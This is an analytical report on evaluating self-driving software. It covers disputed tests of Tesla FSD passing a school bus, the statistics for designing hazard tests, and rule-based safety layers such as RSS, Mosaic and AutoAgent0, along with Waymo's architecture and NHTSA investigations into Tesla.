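On 12 June 2025, three campaign groups staged a test on a street in Austin. The Dawn Project (2025), which led the test, reports that in all eight runs a Tesla Model Y running Full Self-Driving (FSD) version 13.2.9 passed a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign out, then hit a child-sized dummy crossing the road.

If the runs were independent and had the same chance of failure, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for that chance, given eight failures in eight runs, starts at about 63%, the value of $p$ for which $p^8 = 0.025$. This estimate applies only to the software, bus, dummy and street tested. The runs may also have been so alike that they amount to one result repeated eight times.

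Accounts of the test disagree on important details:

- NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* counts six runs instead of eight, which would lower the 63% to 54%.
- Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, describes the car as braking from around 20 mph to a full stop, but too late. In its later report to Congress, The Dawn Project (2026) states that the car didn't brake in any run.
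- The Austin Chronicle reports that the car paused for a few seconds after each impact, then drove on over the dummy.

The diagnosis depends partly on whether the car braked. If it braked late, the dummy may have come out too close for any car to stop, as some commenters objected. With the 0.3-second delay and hard braking assumed in the earlier example, a car at 20 mph needs about 7.7 metres to stop. The group's press release doesn't give the distance between the car and the dummy when it came out. A car that doesn't brake at all has a more basic fault. Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* describes a clip of the same software version in which the screen showed the dummy as a pedestrian but the car didn't slow. That would resemble Alpamayo's failure to act on an obstacle it had detected, although the planner may not receive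 the object in the same form as the screen shows it.

Streetsblog's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?* (2025) reports that the bus was a few hundred yards away when it switched on its signals, just as the car began accelerating to 25 mph. The car would have had well over ten seconds to respond, so the objection about distance doesn't excuse passing the bus.

The Dawn Project wants regulators to ban FSD and the public to boycott Tesla, and it bought a Super Bowl advertisement against the software. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, also runs Green Hills Software, which sells software to carmakers. This doesn't make the videos false, and journalists watched the runs. But a group that wants a failure can choose a street and timing that produce one, and then choose the clips that show it. An independent repeat would therefore be much stronger evidence than another eight runs by the same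 people.

### Owners' counter-tests

Tesla and its supporters had disputed the group's earlier tests. According to Fortune (2022), Tesla's lawyers relied on a claim that FSD was never engaged during a 2022 test, and the group responded with a sworn statement that it was. Some Tesla fans, many of them shareholders, tried to repeat the test with real children until YouTube's moderators intervened.

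One owner told Teslarati that their car had steered around a cardboard child in every one of about eight runs. The article's author discloses that she holds Tesla stock. Eight runs without a failure are as weak as evidence as eight failures, because by the same calculation the true failure rate could be as high as 37%. Another YouTuber's car slowed for people and cardboard figures and went around them, but School Transportation News points out that he never tested it with a school bus.

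These tests used software from 2022 and left out the bus, so they don't contradict the 2025 result. Better evidence about the bus comes from Reuters' *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, based partly on interviews with a former engineer and nine people who had labelled driving video for Tesla. They said the software had recently still struggled to stop for school buses. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla FSD Makes 7 Safety-Critical Errors In LA Test Video* reports that a Tesla also passed a school bus during a Forbes test ride in Los Angeles, but the Dawn Project had supplied the car.

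### Official and press tests

The US government's new-car tests now include automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. In May 2026, the Tesla Model Y became the first car to pass the updated tests, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA says the Tesla Model Y is the first car to pass* (2026). But the tests cover features that help a human driver and don't involve FSD, so the results can't settle the dispute over the bus.

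Recent road tests of FSD don't stage hazards. AMCI Testing (2026), a commercial test firm, drove version 14.3.4 for more than 1,000 miles in fair weather and found it dramatically improved, though still prone to navigation errors. A tester may drive that far without encountering a ball in the road.

A Belgian test in July 2026 offers some evidence about anticipation. Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km with FSD. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), the car was cautious around pedestrians but broke the limit on most of the 30 km/h roads tested near Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. Under the same braking assumptions as before, a car needs 13 metres to stop from 44 km/h, about twice the distance it needs from 30 km/h. A car can therefore be cautious around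 the people it detects and still drive too fast for a child it can't see.

YouTubers have staged more varied hazards on closed tracks. Nedelea (2025), in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Swerves To Avoid A Sideswipe In This Test*, describes a Tesla that swerved away from an aggressive driver and stopped well for a parked car that pulled out. In a later test, another car swerved to reveal a child dummy, and the Tesla dodged the dummy in several runs. Richman, in *Tesla's FSD Is Put to the Ultimate Test*, adds that the Tesla had more trouble with objects still falling or bouncing than with ones that had come to rest. The driver sometimes took over, and the group briefly credited the software with a swerve the driver had made. A proper test therefore needs a record of who was in control throughout each run.

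### A test for the ball

Evaluators can turn the earlier 36-cell example into a test with three ball sizes, three colours, a ball that is moving or still, and a hazard that is present or gone. Every run uses the same street, with a row of parked vans and the car approaching at 30 km/h.

In the "present" runs, the ball either rolls out from between two vans when the car is 25 metres away or is already lying at the edge of the lane. The car passes the test if it reaches the gap between the vans at 20 km/h or less. The limit applies even if the ball has rolled out of sight by then. In some runs, chosen at random, a child dummy follows the ball so that the evaluator can also measure emergency braking.

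In the "gone" runs, nobody follows. Scoring starts when the car has driven past the last van and the pavement beyond is open and empty. The car passes the test if it promptly returns to normal speed.

Suppose the evaluator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in one cell is below 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row would be $0.9^n$. This must be no more than 5%:

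$$0.9^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4$$

Showing a failure rate below 10% takes 29 clean runs per cell, or 1,044 runs for all 36 cells. At five minutes a run, that is 87 hours on a track. A 10% failure rate would still be far too high for a real road, but showing a rate below one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean runs per cell, which is practical only in simulation.

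The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately. If the policy failed 10% of the time in every cell, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of the 36 cells showed no failures by luck. To keep that chance below 5%, the evaluator needs 63 failure-free runs in each cell, or 2,268 in all.

Requiring zero failures also rejects good policies. A policy that fails once in 100 runs would have about ten failures in 1,044 runs, and a 75% chance of passing any one cell. Allowing one failure in 46 runs per cell gives the same assurance about the 10% limit and raises that chance to 92%. The evaluator has to choose the rule before starting, because adding runs after a failure until the policy passes would make the confidence level meaningless.

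### Testing fewer combinations

A fractional design tests a selected part of the combinations. The selection below has 12 cells and needs 348 clean runs instead of 1,044.

| Situation | Small ball | Medium ball | Large ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, hazard present | Red | Yellow | Grey |
| Moving, hazard gone | Yellow | Grey | Red |
| Still, hazard present | Grey | Red | Yellow |
| Still, hazard gone | Red | Yellow | Grey |

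Every size and colour appears once in each situation, and every pairing of size and colour appears at least once. If the policy ignores all small balls, or all grey ones, the test will probably reveal it. But the test can miss a failure that depends on three features together. For example, the 12 cells don't include a small yellow ball moving while the hazard is present, such as a tennis ball rolling into the road. A sensible compromise is to run all 36 cells in a simulator and these 12 on a track, then add to the track tests any other cell where the policy does badly in the simulator.

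An evaluator who only wants to learn which features matter can use far fewer runs by recording the speed at the gap instead of a pass or fail. Suppose the speed varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 km/h. Eight runs in each of the six "present" cells give 24 with a moving ball and 24 with a still one, which is enough to estimate the average difference in speed to within about 1.7 km/h.

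### Harmless controls

To measure overreaction, the test also needs runs where the policy should carry on. One set can leave out the ball, one can replace it with a plastic bag of the same size and speed, and one can put the ball behind a garden fence. If the policy never overreacts in 29 runs of a set, that would put its overreaction rate below 10% for that set.

The bag runs need a looser pass mark than the others. It is reasonable to slow briefly while the object is still hard to identify, so only hard braking or a swerve should count as a failure. The evaluator should mix the bag and ball runs in random order so that a change in the light or road surface doesn't affect only one kind of run.

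### Scoring late resumption

Once the hazard is over, the cost of staying slow is lost time. If the car passes the last van at time $t_0$ and is back at its normal speed $v_0$ at time $t_1$, the time lost is

$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1}\left(1 - \frac{v(t)}{v_0}\right)dt$$

where $v(t)$ is its speed at each moment. A car that crawls at 15 km/h for ten seconds on a 30 km/h street loses five seconds. No formula gives the acceptable loss, but the evaluator can have 20 careful people drive the same runs and count the policy as late if it loses more time than 19 of them did.

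This measure should include only runs in which the car slowed for the ball, because a policy that never slows loses no time. If the car stops and doesn't move again, the evaluator should end the run after a fixed time, such as a minute, and record it as a failure so that the worst delays are still counted.

Evaluators should count early acceleration separately. Waymo's raters deduct 2 points for a safety fault and 1 for hesitation, which is a reasonable ranking, but a single total lets a policy offset early acceleration near the vans by not hesitating elsewhere. Evaluators should also separate cars that never slowed from cars that slowed and then sped up before the gap. Both fail the run, but the first may not have responded to the ball at all, while the second may not have kept it in memory.

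## What does a rule-based safety layer add, and what does it miss?

A developer whose policy fails such tests can retrain it or add a separate rule-based component that catches bad plans before the car follows them. Rules are attractive for rare hazards because an engineer can write a rule about stopped cars without collecting thousands of recordings of them.

### Where the rules act

The simplest design is a checker. The learned policy proposes a plan, and the checker predicts whether that plan leads to a collision, leaves the road or breaks some other written limit. It can veto the plan, or trim it by keeping the path and lowering the speed. The speed limit that cut openpilot's front collisions from 76 to 15 in simulation trims plans in this way. A checker runs on every plan. It needs the positions and speeds of nearby objects, a forecast of their movement and usually a map. (Guidance,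 described earlier, instead changes the plan while the network is still forming it.)

A veto leaves the car without a plan, so a second design adds a conventional planner that can take over. This planner needs everything the checker needs, plus the route. The system can use it only when the learned plan fails, or choose between its plan and the learned one at every step.

Emergency braking is the last resort when no acceptable plan is left. It needs only a reliable sign that a collision is close.

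*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines all three designs. A learned planner and the rule-based PDM-Closed each propose a trajectory. A shared checker projects all other road users forward at their current velocity and rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. The system then uses a scoring formula to pick the better of the remaining trajectories. If neither passes the check, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

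The strength of that braking determines how useful a two-second warning is. A car at speed $v$ is $2v$ metres from a stationary obstacle when the warning comes, and it needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop at deceleration $a$. If it brakes immediately, it stops in time when $v$ is at most $4a$. Both planners originally had their own emergency brake of 4.05 m/s², which stops the car in time at speeds up to 58 km/h. At 8 m/s², the limit is 115 km/h.

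### The safe-distance formula

The best-known set of written limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{v_r + u}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right), \qquad u = v_r + a_r\,\rho$$

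The symbols have these meanings:

- $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, the one that has to keep its distance.
- $v_f$ is the speed of the car or object in front.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_r$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- $u$ is the speed it would then have reached by the end of that time.
- $b_r$ is the least it will brake after that.
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car.

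The first term is the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the second is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. A negative result counts as zero.

Take a stationary object ahead of a car doing 13.4 m/s (48 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s². The last term is zero, because the object isn't moving:

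$$d_{\min} = \frac{13.4 + 14.4}{2} \times 0.5 + \frac{14.4^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 33 \text{ metres}$$

If the object were instead a car also travelling at 13.4 m/s that could brake at up to 8 m/s², the safe distance would fall to about 22 metres.

When the distance becomes too short, the rear car may still accelerate within the limit for $\rho$ seconds. It must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the distance is safe again. RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance and requires a response only when both distances are too short, so a car doesn't have to brake for every vehicle in the next lane.

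The results depend heavily on the chosen values. Increasing the response time from half a second to one second raises the result from 33 metres to 44. If the front car could brake infinitely hard, the last term would be zero and every moving car would be treated as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to set the values.

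### A child who might step out

The same reasoning gives a speed limit beside hidden space. Suppose a child could step out 10 metres ahead. With the same response time and braking, and no acceleration, the car can stop in time if

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{8} \le 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \le -2 + \sqrt{84} \approx 7.2 \text{ m/s}$$

That is about 26 km/h, a modest reduction on a 30 km/h street. But a row of parked cars has a gap every six metres or so, and as the moving car approaches each gap, the distance at which a child could appear shrinks towards zero. The next table gives the highest safe speed for shorter distances and the time needed to drive a 200-metre street at that speed. At 30 km/h, the drive takes 24 seconds.

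| Where a child could appear | Highest speed, 0.5 s response and 4 m/s² | Time for the street | Highest speed, 0.3 s response and 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m ahead | 26 km/h | 28 s | 38 km/h |
| 5 m ahead | 17 km/h | 43 s | 25 km/h |
| 3 m ahead | 12 km/h | 61 s | 18 km/h |
| 1 m ahead | 5 km/h | 137 s | 8 km/h |

A car that allowed for a child appearing one metre ahead would have to drive past every row of parked cars at walking pace. Faster responses and harder braking would let it go faster, but it would still be far slower than the traffic behind it.

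RSS avoids this by assumption. Its fourth informal rule is to be careful where visibility is limited, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car drive on the assumption that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't step out in front of it. They argue that a car prepared for every possibility would confuse other drivers and block traffic. The assumption is defensible for an ordinary row of parked cars, but a ball rolling out from between them is evidence that it may be wrong this time. RSS allows its assumptions to vary with the scene, so this one could be dropped when a ball appears, but an engineer would have to write that exception and the software would have to recognise the ball.

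*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the worst case with a limit on probability. The car must keep its chance of staying safe over a chosen period at or above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the risk the designer will accept. To estimate that chance, the software simulates many runs in which the car drives normally until a pedestrian comes into view, then brakes hard. If the chance drops below $1-\epsilon$, the controller must choose an action that raises it.

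Such a limit can handle the ball if the probabilities are right. Suppose a child steps out of a given gap once in a million passes, and a car doing 30 km/h would hit half of these children. The risk is one in two million, which a designer might accept. If a ball raises the chance of a child to 30%, as in the earlier example, the risk at the same speed is 15% and the car has to slow down. The same rule covers both cases, but it now depends on the 30% figure to represent what the ball means, and an engineer has to estimate that figure or a network has to learn it.

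### What a written limit guarantees

Unlike a learned policy, a distance formula doesn't need examples of a hazard. Alpamayo's collisions with stopped cars probably came partly from a lack of such examples. The RSS formula requires a distance of 33 metres even if the training data contains no stopped cars.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that a car that follows the rule will never hit the car in front. The distance must become unsafe before any collision, and at that moment the car still has just enough room to respond and stop. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of RSS with theorem-proving software and used the proof to derive monitors that can test whether a simulated car stays within the model.

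Comparable assurance is hard to get from test driving alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count.

Rules are also easier to audit than the weights of a neural network. *Mosaic* records which planner proposed each rejected plan and why it was rejected. After a crash, an investigator could compare the recorded distance with the distance the rule required.

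However, the RSS proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed, or if ice prevents the rear car from braking at $b_r$. The proof also covers only collisions for which the car would be responsible. For example, if a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible under RSS.

A plan can also satisfy every distance rule and still be bad. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) inserted faulty high-level commands into a highway simulator and found that conventional safety checks did not detect them. The faults threatened the car's ability to complete its task, which those checks don't cover.

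### Driving with and without a rule layer

In the *Mosaic* experiments, the learned planner and PDM-Closed each caused 25 at-fault collisions when driving alone. Combined, with the shared checker and the stronger emergency brake, they caused 16. Le Large and colleagues attribute the drop in collisions to the checking, and the better overall driving to choosing between the two planners at each step. On interPlan, a set of unusual and highly interactive scenes, the combination scored 54.1 out of 100, compared with 44.1 for the learned planner and 41.2 for PDM-Closed.

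These planners receive a list of road users instead of camera images, so the result provides little evidence about perception errors. The learned planner already had some rule-based processing, so this wasn't a comparison between a purely learned system and a hybrid.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds rules to a true end-to-end policy, SparseDriveV2, which drives with six cameras. The tests used all 200 *Fail2Drive* routes, half of them ordinary and half changed. The components went in one at a time:

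| System | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With rule checks and refined perception | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With a recovery planner as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same system, given true positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule checks alone prevented 79% of collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes. When the checker rejected a plan, the car could only brake, and often it could not continue. Refining perception prevented more collisions and also removed false detections that had been stopping the car.

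The recovery planner gets the car moving again. A language model chooses one of 15 manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing on the left, and conventional software computes and checks the trajectories. Success rose by more than nine points, but collisions nearly tripled, because a car that tries to get past an obstacle has more chances to hit something.

The simulator pauses while the language model works, so the last two rows don't show what would happen on a road. A typical request took 4.2 seconds, and a car travelling at 30 km/h covers 35 metres in that time. The checks that need no language model are much faster, and they account for most of the fall in collisions.

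Part of the rule layer's benefit may come from better sensing. SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the checker's detector also uses lidar and radar. The researchers also gave that detector extra training on pedestrians and obstacles in CARLA. The experiments don't separate the effect of better sensing from the effect of the rules.

### False interventions

A false intervention occurs when the rule layer brakes or swerves even though the learned plan was fine. Even a very low error rate matters because the checks run so often. At ten checks a second, one false intervention per million checks means one about every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that would be about 360 a day.

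Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this also delays justified braking. One monitor in the *AutoAgent0* experiments measured uncertainty in the policy's scores for its candidate plans and intervened only after three high readings in a row. In one scene, the readings didn't stay high long enough to trigger the monitor, and the car hit a pedestrian in the lane.

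The ordinary routes give some idea of the cost of unnecessary caution. The researchers compared several safety layers around SparseDriveV2, with one run on each of 80 ordinary and 80 changed routes:

| Added to SparseDriveV2 | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| RSS braking | 66.2% | 45.0% |
| An optimiser that adjusts speed along the planned path | 55.0% | 42.5% |
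| The uncertainty monitor | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| The full AutoAgent0 system | 82.5% | 85.0% |

The policy completed 60 ordinary routes without RSS braking, but failed to complete seven of them when the braking was added. Some of these failures may not be false interventions, because the car may have stopped for a good reason and then failed to start again. With only one run per route, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

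The comparison also puts RSS at a disadvantage because a safety layer could replace the learned plan only if its own proposal scored higher, and the score rewards progress. In one scene with animals crossing, RSS proposed braking, but its proposal did not score higher, so the car followed the original plan and hit an animal. If RSS had been able to brake regardless of the score, it might have prevented more collisions, though perhaps with more stops.

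*AutoAgent0* tested the full system on 34 routes with six values of the checker's threshold, and the results make the trade-off clearer. The collision counts below are the reported rates multiplied by 34.

| Score a plan needs to pass | Share of checks that rejected the plan | Collisions | Routes that timed out | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.40 | 0.7% | 4 | 2 | 85.3% |
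| 0.43 | 1.1% | 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.45 | 1.0% | 5 | 2 | 82.4% |
| 0.60 | 4.2% | 1 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 8.6% | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

The strictest checker prevented every collision but left the car stuck on more than a third of the routes. The small differences between 0.40 and 0.45 are probably noise, so 0.43 may not be the best value elsewhere.

False interventions don't have to be this common. On *Fail2Drive*'s scenes with harmless objects, the full system succeeded as often as SparseDriveV2. But slowing briefly for no reason doesn't make a route fail, and neither *AutoAgent0* nor the part of *Mosaic* that measures collisions counts unnecessary braking directly.

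### How a rule layer treats the ball

In a typical braking controller, such as the one Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use for their experiments, each detected object calls for a certain amount of braking, and the car obeys the largest demand:

$$\text{action} = q\Big(\max_{o}\, d(x_o)\Big)$$

Here $x_o$ is the state of object $o$ (its distance, sideways position and time to collision), $d$ converts that state into a braking demand, and $q$ converts the largest demand into an action such as slowing or hard braking. A ball in the lane produces a demand because the car might hit it, but that demand falls to zero once the ball has rolled clear. The child behind the van isn't on the list of objects, so nothing then keeps the car slow.

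The checker in *AutoAgent0* can even favour the less cautious plan. Leaving out a separate check on the route, it scores a plan as

$$C \cdot D \cdot V \cdot \frac{5T + 5P + 2L}{12}$$

$C$ is 0 if the software predicts a collision and 1 otherwise. $D$ is 1 if the plan ends on the road, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road. $V$ is 0 if the plan's time to collision with a pedestrian is too short, and $T$ is 0 if its time to collision with anything is too short. $P$ is the distance covered as a share of what a car would cover at 5 m/s, capped at 1. $L$ is 1 if the car ends near the middle of a lane.

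Suppose the car has slowed to 15 km/h and the ball has just disappeared under a van. The policy offers two plans, one that stays at 15 km/h and one that speeds up, and neither leads to a predicted collision. Over the four seconds of the plan, the slow one covers 16.7 metres out of an expected 20, so $P$ is 0.83 and the score is 0.93. The faster plan covers more than 20 metres and scores 1. SparseDriveV2 ranks plans by this score, so it would choose to speed up. The safety layer could therefore override a policy that had correctly learned to wait for the child.

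The rules can also fail when a child is visible, because neither *AutoAgent0*'s software nor RSS takes into account whether the child is staring at a ball in the road. *AutoAgent0*'s software treats a pedestrian moving at less than 0.3 m/s as stationary and predicts that the pedestrian will stay put. RSS is more cautious on a residential street, where the car must be able to stop outside a 50 cm circle around someone standing in the road. On roads where cars have priority, RSS lets the car assume that people on the pavement will stay there.

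An engineer could add a rule for balls, but it is harder to specify when the rule should stop applying than when it should start. RSS braking can end as soon as the distance is safe, and the version in *AutoAgent0* releases the brake after three safe readings in a row. A rule for balls might keep the car below 20 km/h until it has passed the last parked vehicle, or until the pavement has been in full view for four seconds. The software would then have to identify which vehicles could hide a child and which parts of the pavement are in view. Each new rule can also conflict with an old one, as in the Waymo fault with school buses, where a feature for clearing the way cut short a correct wait.

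### When both parts use the same perception

A safety layer is most useful when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the policy it checks. Suppose each misses a child once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both miss the same child once in a million encounters. If both rely on one detector, they miss the child together once in 1,000, so the safety layer catches none of the policy's misses. Even if only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as low sun in the camera, both fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often as if the misses were independent.

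Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want at least two independent subsystems that can detect any given object. Separate sensors help but may not be enough, because two networks trained on the same recordings can both fail to recognise an unfamiliar animal, even if one uses cameras and the other lidar.

Shared perception can also cause false interventions. The controller just described applies the hardest braking that any detection triggers, so a single false detection can make the car brake hard even if every other detection is correct.

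Results from *AutoAgent0* are consistent with a checker helping less when it shares perception with the policy it checks. The checker always used a detector based on BridgeDrive. On the changed routes, adding the full system removed 57% of the UniAD policy's failures and 60% of SparseDriveV2's, but only 41% of BridgeDrive's. This is weak evidence, because BridgeDrive was already the best driver and its remaining failures may have been harder to prevent. The benefit of true positions is clearer. Using them with the full system raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 83.4% to 90.3%, so perception errors probably accounted for about two-fifths of the remaining failures.

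Pham and colleagues' software can find some of the objects a detector has missed. It places an imaginary object at different points in the scene and records where the object would change the braking decision. It then examines those parts of the image at higher resolution. On three datasets, this method led to the same action as searching the whole image at high resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, and it used about a quarter of the pixels.

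Using a high-resolution detector can recover a distant car that was only a few pixels wide, but it can't correct mistakes that this detector also makes or reveal a child hidden behind a van. The same test could, however, mark the gap between two vans as a place where a child would matter, without detecting one.

### Can a short list of rules be enough?

Defenders of end-to-end driving argue that the meanings of objects can't be listed. An engineer who writes a rule for balls still needs rules for a frisbee, a runaway pushchair and a dog trailing a lead. Each rule needs exceptions, such as for a ball that has lain in the gutter since yesterday, and the exceptions depend on one another. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that engineers can spend years on rules for rare situations that human drivers handle intuitively. People manage without such rules because they understand what children do. If a network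 can acquire that understanding from driving and text, it could respond sensibly to an object that no engineer has thought of.

The best reply is that a few physical limits don't require such understanding. A car needs about 33 metres to stop from 48 km/h under the earlier assumptions, whatever is in the way. In one of the *Fail2Drive* scenes where a wall has a picture of a road on it, SparseDriveV2 crashed when driving alone, but the AutoAgent0 system detected the obstacle, waited, and drove on once it was gone. The checker didn't have to identify the wall or infer why someone had put it there.

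This reply is convincing for objects that the sensors detect in the car's path. *Fail2Drive*'s rule-based expert also did well, although it had true positions and its designers had extended its rules to the test scenes. For a hidden child, the physical limit depends on where a child might be, and the ball is evidence of that. A limit that ignores the ball is either too strict for every street with parked cars or too lax for this one.

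The two approaches can still divide the work. On the street with the ball, a written limit could keep the car below 26 km/h wherever someone could step out 10 metres ahead, and the learned policy could decide when to go slower. This only works if the rule layer never pushes the car to speed up towards the limit, and a score that rewards progress doesn't ensure that.

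## How do deployed systems combine learning and rules, and how have they fared?

Waymo already pairs a learned planner with a separate check on its plans. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the learned part, which the company calls its foundation model, has three components:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects as well as learned vectors.
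- A vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this component can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.
- A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectories.

Waymo's system falls somewhere between an end-to-end policy and a modular system. During training, error signals pass back through the whole model, as in an end-to-end policy, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road features that other software can inspect. A separate validation layer on the car checks each trajectory.

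Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it gave up its many small models because they became impossible to maintain at scale, but that it rejects a pure end-to-end network because engineers can't easily see how one reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that a car can't start again after a mistake. He says Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found they didn't meet its safety standard. Axios points out that Waymo has an interest in this argument, since the standards it recommends favour a company with a long head start.

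The validation layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws, but it isn't just a list of rules. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. Waymo doesn't explain in either account which limits engineers wrote by hand, how often the layer rejects a plan, or what the car does after a rejection.

It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is of the planner. According to Waymo, the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, it could miss the same hazards as the planner.

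### The case for a single network

Tesla's version 12 replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network. Nebot and Berrio Perez, whose account is favourable to Tesla, argue that a network trained on enough driving responds sensibly to construction zones and emergency vehicles without anyone programming those responses. They say reinforcement learning on rare cases can then make it safer than the drivers it learned from. They also estimate that Waymo's hardware costs about ten times as much per vehicle as Tesla's camera-only system.

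Axios groups the British company Wayve with Tesla. These developers claim that their networks can reason in a humanlike way, and they hope that better models and more data will substitute for the years of testing Waymo has done. Some also consider detailed maps unnecessary.

The phrase "a single network" fits Tesla's planner better than it fits FSD as a whole, which also has a system meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's account doesn't establish whether this system uses written rules or a learned model. In a privately owned Tesla, the most important check on the plan is the driver, who must be ready to take over.

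Mobileye's researchers argued the opposite with RSS, the safe-distance model described earlier, but their paper doesn't show how Mobileye's current products divide the work. NVIDIA favours running a conventional safety system beside the learned planner. The published research on Alpamayo covers the learned planner in detail but can't show how often the conventional system would have to intervene on the road.

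### Teslas that ran red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations with FSD engaged. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. Most reports involve red lights or driving into oncoming lanes.

In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with another vehicle. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely for the light and then moved off too soon, much as Waymo's cars did at school buses. In other complaints, the car didn't stop properly or its screen showed the wrong signal. A wrong signal on the screen suggests a perception error, whereas a car that displays a red light correctly and still drives through it probably has a planning problem.

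Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the fault may be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but NHTSA doesn't describe the change. If it affected only that junction, it was closer to a map correction than to an improvement in how FSD handles red lights.

The investigation still appears to be open. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which runs to mid-October 2026, lists no recall or other outcome from it. 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations* puts the later count of violations at 80 or more, though this car-news site is a weak source.

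A newer case concerns school zones, where the right speed depends on the time of day. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

### Teslas in glare and dust

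NHTSA's other investigation of FSD is about poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to recognise that glare or something in the air was impairing the cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

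A safe-distance rule that relied on the same cameras wouldn't have prevented those crashes. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. A second sensor might have helped, whether the planner was learned or rule-based.

Tesla began work on an update to its visibility warnings on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, which it estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles. It was still asking Tesla for data in July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends lists no outcome for this investigation either.

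### A Tesla at a closed freeway

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, that police had marked with cones, flares and emergency lights. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on.

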